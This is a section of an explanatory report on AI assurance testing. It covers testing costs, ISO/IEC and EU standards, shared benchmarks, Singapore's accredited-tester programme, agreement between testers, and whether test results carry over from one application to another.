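Companies may not have time to do all this for every application. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), many of the pilot's tests took the company and its tester 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks. At that rate, testing 20 applications would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or half a year to a year of one person's work. A few of the pilot's tests took hundreds of hours each, and re-testing adds more.

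The pilot's figure may also understate the effort a thorough test takes, because time was short and most of the tests were small. But some useful tests take little time. The Changi General Hospital test took about 30 hours and showed that some recommendations were right even though the extracted facts were wrong.

Reusing the test design can save a lot of work. Resaro published the method it used to test Singapore Airlines' search assistant so that testers of similar assistants could follow it. The method splits the assistant's answer and the correct answer into separate claims, compares the two sets, and tests document retrieval separately. Another company could use the same steps, scoring code and method of adding misspellings, but would have to replace the airline's 2,800 questions.

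Suppose a company's first test takes 80 hours, with 45 for choosing metrics and writing scripts and 35 for labelling and analysis. If a template cuts the 45 hours to 10 for each later application of the same kind, but labelling and analysis still take 35, testing ten applications takes 485 hours instead of 800.

Shared components save work in a similar way. If ten applications use the same personal-data filter, one team can test its basic performance once, and each application's team can test only what is new to its application, such as policy numbers. But a fault in the filter affects all ten applications, so the shared test should be more thorough than any single team's would have been.

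Companies can also match the amount of testing to the risk. They can use simple tests for minor risks and, as IMDA suggests, test a small sample before running a full test. A tool that suggests titles for internal newsletters, for example, may need only an afternoon of checking.

If the insurer summarises 50,000 documents a year and relies on the hospital's rate of 4.3%, it will expect about 2,100 summaries with serious errors. At the 13.2% rate from its own sample, which took 30 hours to label, there would be about 6,600.

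## Standards, accredited testers and shared test data

Unlike the insurer, which had to redo much of the hospital's testing, a shop that sells kettles can rely on a laboratory's report on their electrical safety, because the industry has agreed how to test a kettle. A standard for current leaking to the metal casing sets the test voltage, how to connect the meter and the highest acceptable reading. The laboratory checks its meter against a resistor of known value, and an independent body checks the laboratory. Several laboratories also measure identical samples from time to time to see whether their results match.

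At the end of 2026, AI testing has some written methods, patchy shared test data and its first few accredited testers, but very little evidence on whether different testers' results agree.

### Written methods

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. The table gives the latest listed stage of seven documents. "TR" marks a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. "TS" marks a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject isn't yet ready for a full standard.

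| ISO/IEC document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Published March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks: formal methods | Published August 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks: statistical methods | Draft, voting closed |
| TS 42119-2 | Testing of AI: overview | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Testing of AI: verification and validation | Final production, edition dated October 2025 |
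| TS 42119-7 | Testing of AI: red teaming | New project, April 2025 |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing of AI: generative systems that answer text prompts with text | New project, with a working draft |

The robustness documents mostly explain how to choose and run a method. ISO/IEC (2021) gives background on existing methods, and ISO/IEC (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal proofs. ISO takes the same approach in its draft on statistical methods. A tester still has to decide which inputs matter for the application and how large a change in those inputs the application should withstand.

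ISO (2025) adapts ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI testing in general. Testers choose tests based on a system's risks, much as in IMDA's Starter Kit. The companion document on verification and validation covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC say the red-teaming project will give guidance on finding risks and on planning and running an exercise.

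Singapore is promoting 42119-8. IMDA and the government agency Enterprise Singapore presented it in April 2026 at an ISO/IEC meeting in Singapore that drew more than 250 experts (Ler, 2026, *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*). The document will cover red teaming, ways to analyse and interpret results, and good practice in documentation. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, on a scale where publication is stage 60, and IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that ISO standards usually take several years of review and voting. 42119-8 also builds on the red-teaming document, so a delay to that document could hold it up. It covers only text inputs and outputs, so a company that tests an image generator or an agent's payments will need something else.

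A kettle standard also sets a limit on leakage, but AI standards tend not to include such limits. According to the AI Standards Hub, which catalogues them, an ISO/IEC guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary with the system.

### What the EU's delay does to demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies a legal reason to follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise, according to the Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*. An ISO document doesn't have this effect by itself. The Commission prefers to build on international standards, but it asked for a new European standard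 on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the Act.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment and recruitment, were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), was to make sure companies have the standards before the duties begin. The delay also gives the standards committees more time, which they clearly needed. A bank with a credit model can put off buying tests for another year but will still need them, so the delay probably postpones demand for testing more than it reduces it.

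In October 2025 the European standards bodies took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including setting up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The Commission announced the first citation of a standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). EN 18286 covers only quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Like AI Verify's process checks, it concerns how a company manages its work, so a bank could follow it and still use an inaccurate credit model.

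The Commission has also asked for standards on accuracy and robustness, but Danish Standards' list from July 2026 includes no general standard for either. It does include drafts on cybersecurity, bias, risk management and computer vision. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives a likely reason for the slow progress: the regulator wants standards in areas with no existing state of the art. A kettle standard can record what engineers already do, but a committee on chatbot accuracy would first have to settle questions that researchers still dispute, such as what counts as a faithful answer.

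### Shared test data

A benchmark with agreed answers is the closest thing AI testing has to a physical reference standard, such as a resistor of known value used to check a meter. Two companies that run the same good benchmark on similar applications can compare their scores. IMDA gives this comparability as a reason to use public benchmarks, provided they represent the application's real context.

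Most contexts have no benchmark of their own. Law is the only profession in IMDA's list of core benchmarks, and that benchmark was still in development in January 2026. The list has nothing specific to medicine, finance or hiring. IMDA says more context-specific benchmarks are needed and that the industry has to address this gap together. In 2023, IMDA was already describing tests for particular fields, such as human resources, and for particular cultures as under-developed, according to ZDNET's *Global players look to create baseline to evaluate generative AI applications*. Two years later the shortage remained, and most of the pilot's testers struggled to find suitable data.

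The work is large but not impossible. If a region of ten countries wants 200 questions for each of ten sectors in each country, it needs 20,000 questions. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write and check each one, the total is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's time. Keeping the answers right as laws and guidelines change is harder, and it means somebody has to keep paying experts after the launch.

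Published test questions become less reliable over time because they can end up in the training data of later models, or a developer can adjust an application until it passes them. Scores then rise without any improvement in real use. Keeping some questions private helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good.

IMDA also wants more leaderboards, which list the scores of many systems on the same test, to help developers make sense of their results. If a hospital's chatbot scores 88% on a set of clinical questions, that would look strong if similar chatbots got 70%, but weak if they got 97%. Developers can't use a leaderboard alone to decide what score is good enough, though. If every chatbot on it gives dangerous advice in 3% of answers, even the best one may be unfit for patients.

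### Accredited testers

Companies have had little information to help them choose an outside tester. In May 2026 The Straits Times quoted Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung as saying that many testers may simply run open-source benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. Seah Hee Chuan, chief executive of Knovel Engineering, said that many organisations claim rigorous methods but differ in how deep and broad their testing is. Both run firms that compete with the testers they criticise, and neither gave figures. Their complaint is still plausible, because generic prompts are cheap to run and a client may not be able to tell from the report whether the testing was more thorough than that.

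The AI Verify Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme that month, and the programme has since opened. On 14 October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The assessment covers testing competence, track record, ability to deliver and finances (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Firms pay no fee. All five had already tested applications in the foundation's pilot or its Sandbox.

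According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a page written before the programme's launch, assessors compare the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. This could exclude some of the testers Leung described, since the kit asks for tests that suit the application. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so a bank can't use it to choose a tester for an ordinary credit model.

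Accreditation lasts a year and applies to particular skills. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), Ng said that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system. A hospital should therefore ask what a firm's accreditation covers, because a firm with proven skill in attacking chatbots may not know whether a recommended dose is right.

The AI Verify Foundation's conditions for the scheme leave out differences in deployment, problems that arise when an application connects to other companies' systems, and changes made after the test, all common reasons for an application to behave differently in use. Testers sometimes expect more from the scheme than it offers. The foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that April Chin of Resaro said at an event in May that accreditation brings independent evidence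 of how a product will perform in the real world.

A laboratory that measures leakage current can also prove its skill by testing a sample whose correct reading is already known. The equivalent for AI would be an application with planted faults. For example, an organiser could build a hospital chatbot that retrieves the wrong leaflet for certain scans and reveals one patient's address, then count how many faults each applicant finds. The programme's published criteria don't mention such a test. It would check Leung's complaint more directly than a document review, because a tester who runs only generic prompts would probably miss the wrong leaflet.

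Other countries have related schemes. CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, now accredits firms that test the security of generative AI systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. In November 2025, the British certification company BSI (2025) announced that the UK's national accreditation body had approved it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate covers how a company manages AI, so it isn't a test result. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has called for minimum standards for AI testing, like those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors (The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*).

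### Whether testers agree

Few people have checked whether two testers would reach the same result on the same application. Singapore's Sandbox can't show whether testers would agree, because it pairs each application with one tester. Changi General Hospital has worked with two firms, but on different applications.

Testers can agree very closely once they settle the details of the method. The best evidence is the 2024 exercise on school maths problems, in which sharing code almost eliminated the gap between the US and Singapore institutes' results. Sharing code may not bring red teamers' results nearly as close, because they choose their own prompts, while the institutes worked from set questions with definite answers.

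Japan and the UK have also jointly tested whether language models' safeguards hold up outside English. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions this work but gives no figure for how closely the results agreed. It treats reproducibility as an unsolved problem. Standards bodies' definitions of terms such as risk and evidence only partly overlap, and laboratories' procedures are rarely compatible. The ITU suggests starting with a shared glossary, which matters because two testers who define "faithfulness" differently can disagree by 30 points without either making a mistake.

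A comparison between testers wouldn't need to be complicated. Suppose five firms each send 400 prompts of their own to the same chatbot and report failure rates of 3%, 5%, 6%, 9% and 12%. If the company's limit is 8%, three testers would pass the chatbot and two would fail it. Laboratories in other fields split this kind of spread into two parts:

*s*²(total) = *s*²(between testers) + *s*²(chance).

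Here the average is 7% and the total variance is 12.5 squared percentage points. With 400 prompts, chance alone would produce a variance of about 1.6. The other 10.9 comes from differences between the testers, such as their prompts and judges, so more prompts per tester would barely reduce the variance. If the results follow a bell curve, two testers like these would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Five testers are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, but a buyer could use even a rough estimate to judge how much to rely on one firm's report.

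The firms could then score each other's saved answers to find out how much of the gap comes from their judges. An accreditation scheme is well placed to organise this, since it already has several testers and a reason to compare them.

### Whether standards will make results portable

IMDA and Enterprise Singapore expect 42119-8 to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. IDM describes the comparison as being across organisations and jurisdictions. The ITU reports a similar hope that an initiative by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI will give a test run in Nairobi the same weight in New York.

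The Appia Foundation, an industry body that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June with members including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens, plans shared testing criteria with what it calls evidence pass-through. If a supplier shows that its component meets the relevant criteria, companies that build on the component can reuse the evidence and assess only their own part (Computer Weekly, *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI*). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise presents third-party checks as a source of clearer, more reusable evidence. Reuse is appealing because testing every application from scratch is expensive, but model developers also gain if their customers accept old results.

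In its Starter Kit, IMDA hopes to codify standards for testing but rejects a universal baseline because testing depends so much on context. On this view, standards can give everyone the same procedure, but the results still apply only to the use tested.

The two views are partly about different things, because a result can be reproducible without being portable to another application. Even if ten accredited testers had confirmed the hospital's error rate, the insurer's would still have been about three times as high. The evidence on portability supports the Starter Kit's view. Llama 3 8B looked very safe when tested alone but gave far more unsafe answers when it had documents to read. A company that accepted the first result as evidence that its document chatbot was safe would have been badly wrong, even if the supplier had followed the standard carefully.

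Test results for some components can still carry over to the products that use them. UL, a US safety certifier, has long done something similar with electrical parts. When it tests a power supply, its report lists conditions of acceptability, such as a maximum temperature, which a manufacturer must meet to rely on the test when building the part into a product. A filter for identity numbers could come with a similar list, limiting the result to typed text, certain number formats and one software version. For a language model, the list would have to cover at least the instructions, the documents and the users' languages, and nobody knows yet how much each of these can change before the result no longer applies.

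Standards could also help with portability in a less ambitious way, by specifying what a test report must contain. 42119-8 is due to include good practice in documentation. If a standard required reports to include exact versions, definitions of errors and separate results for each kind of input, a buyer could at least make a forecast. The insurer's forecast, for example, depended on the hospital's separate error rates for each document type.
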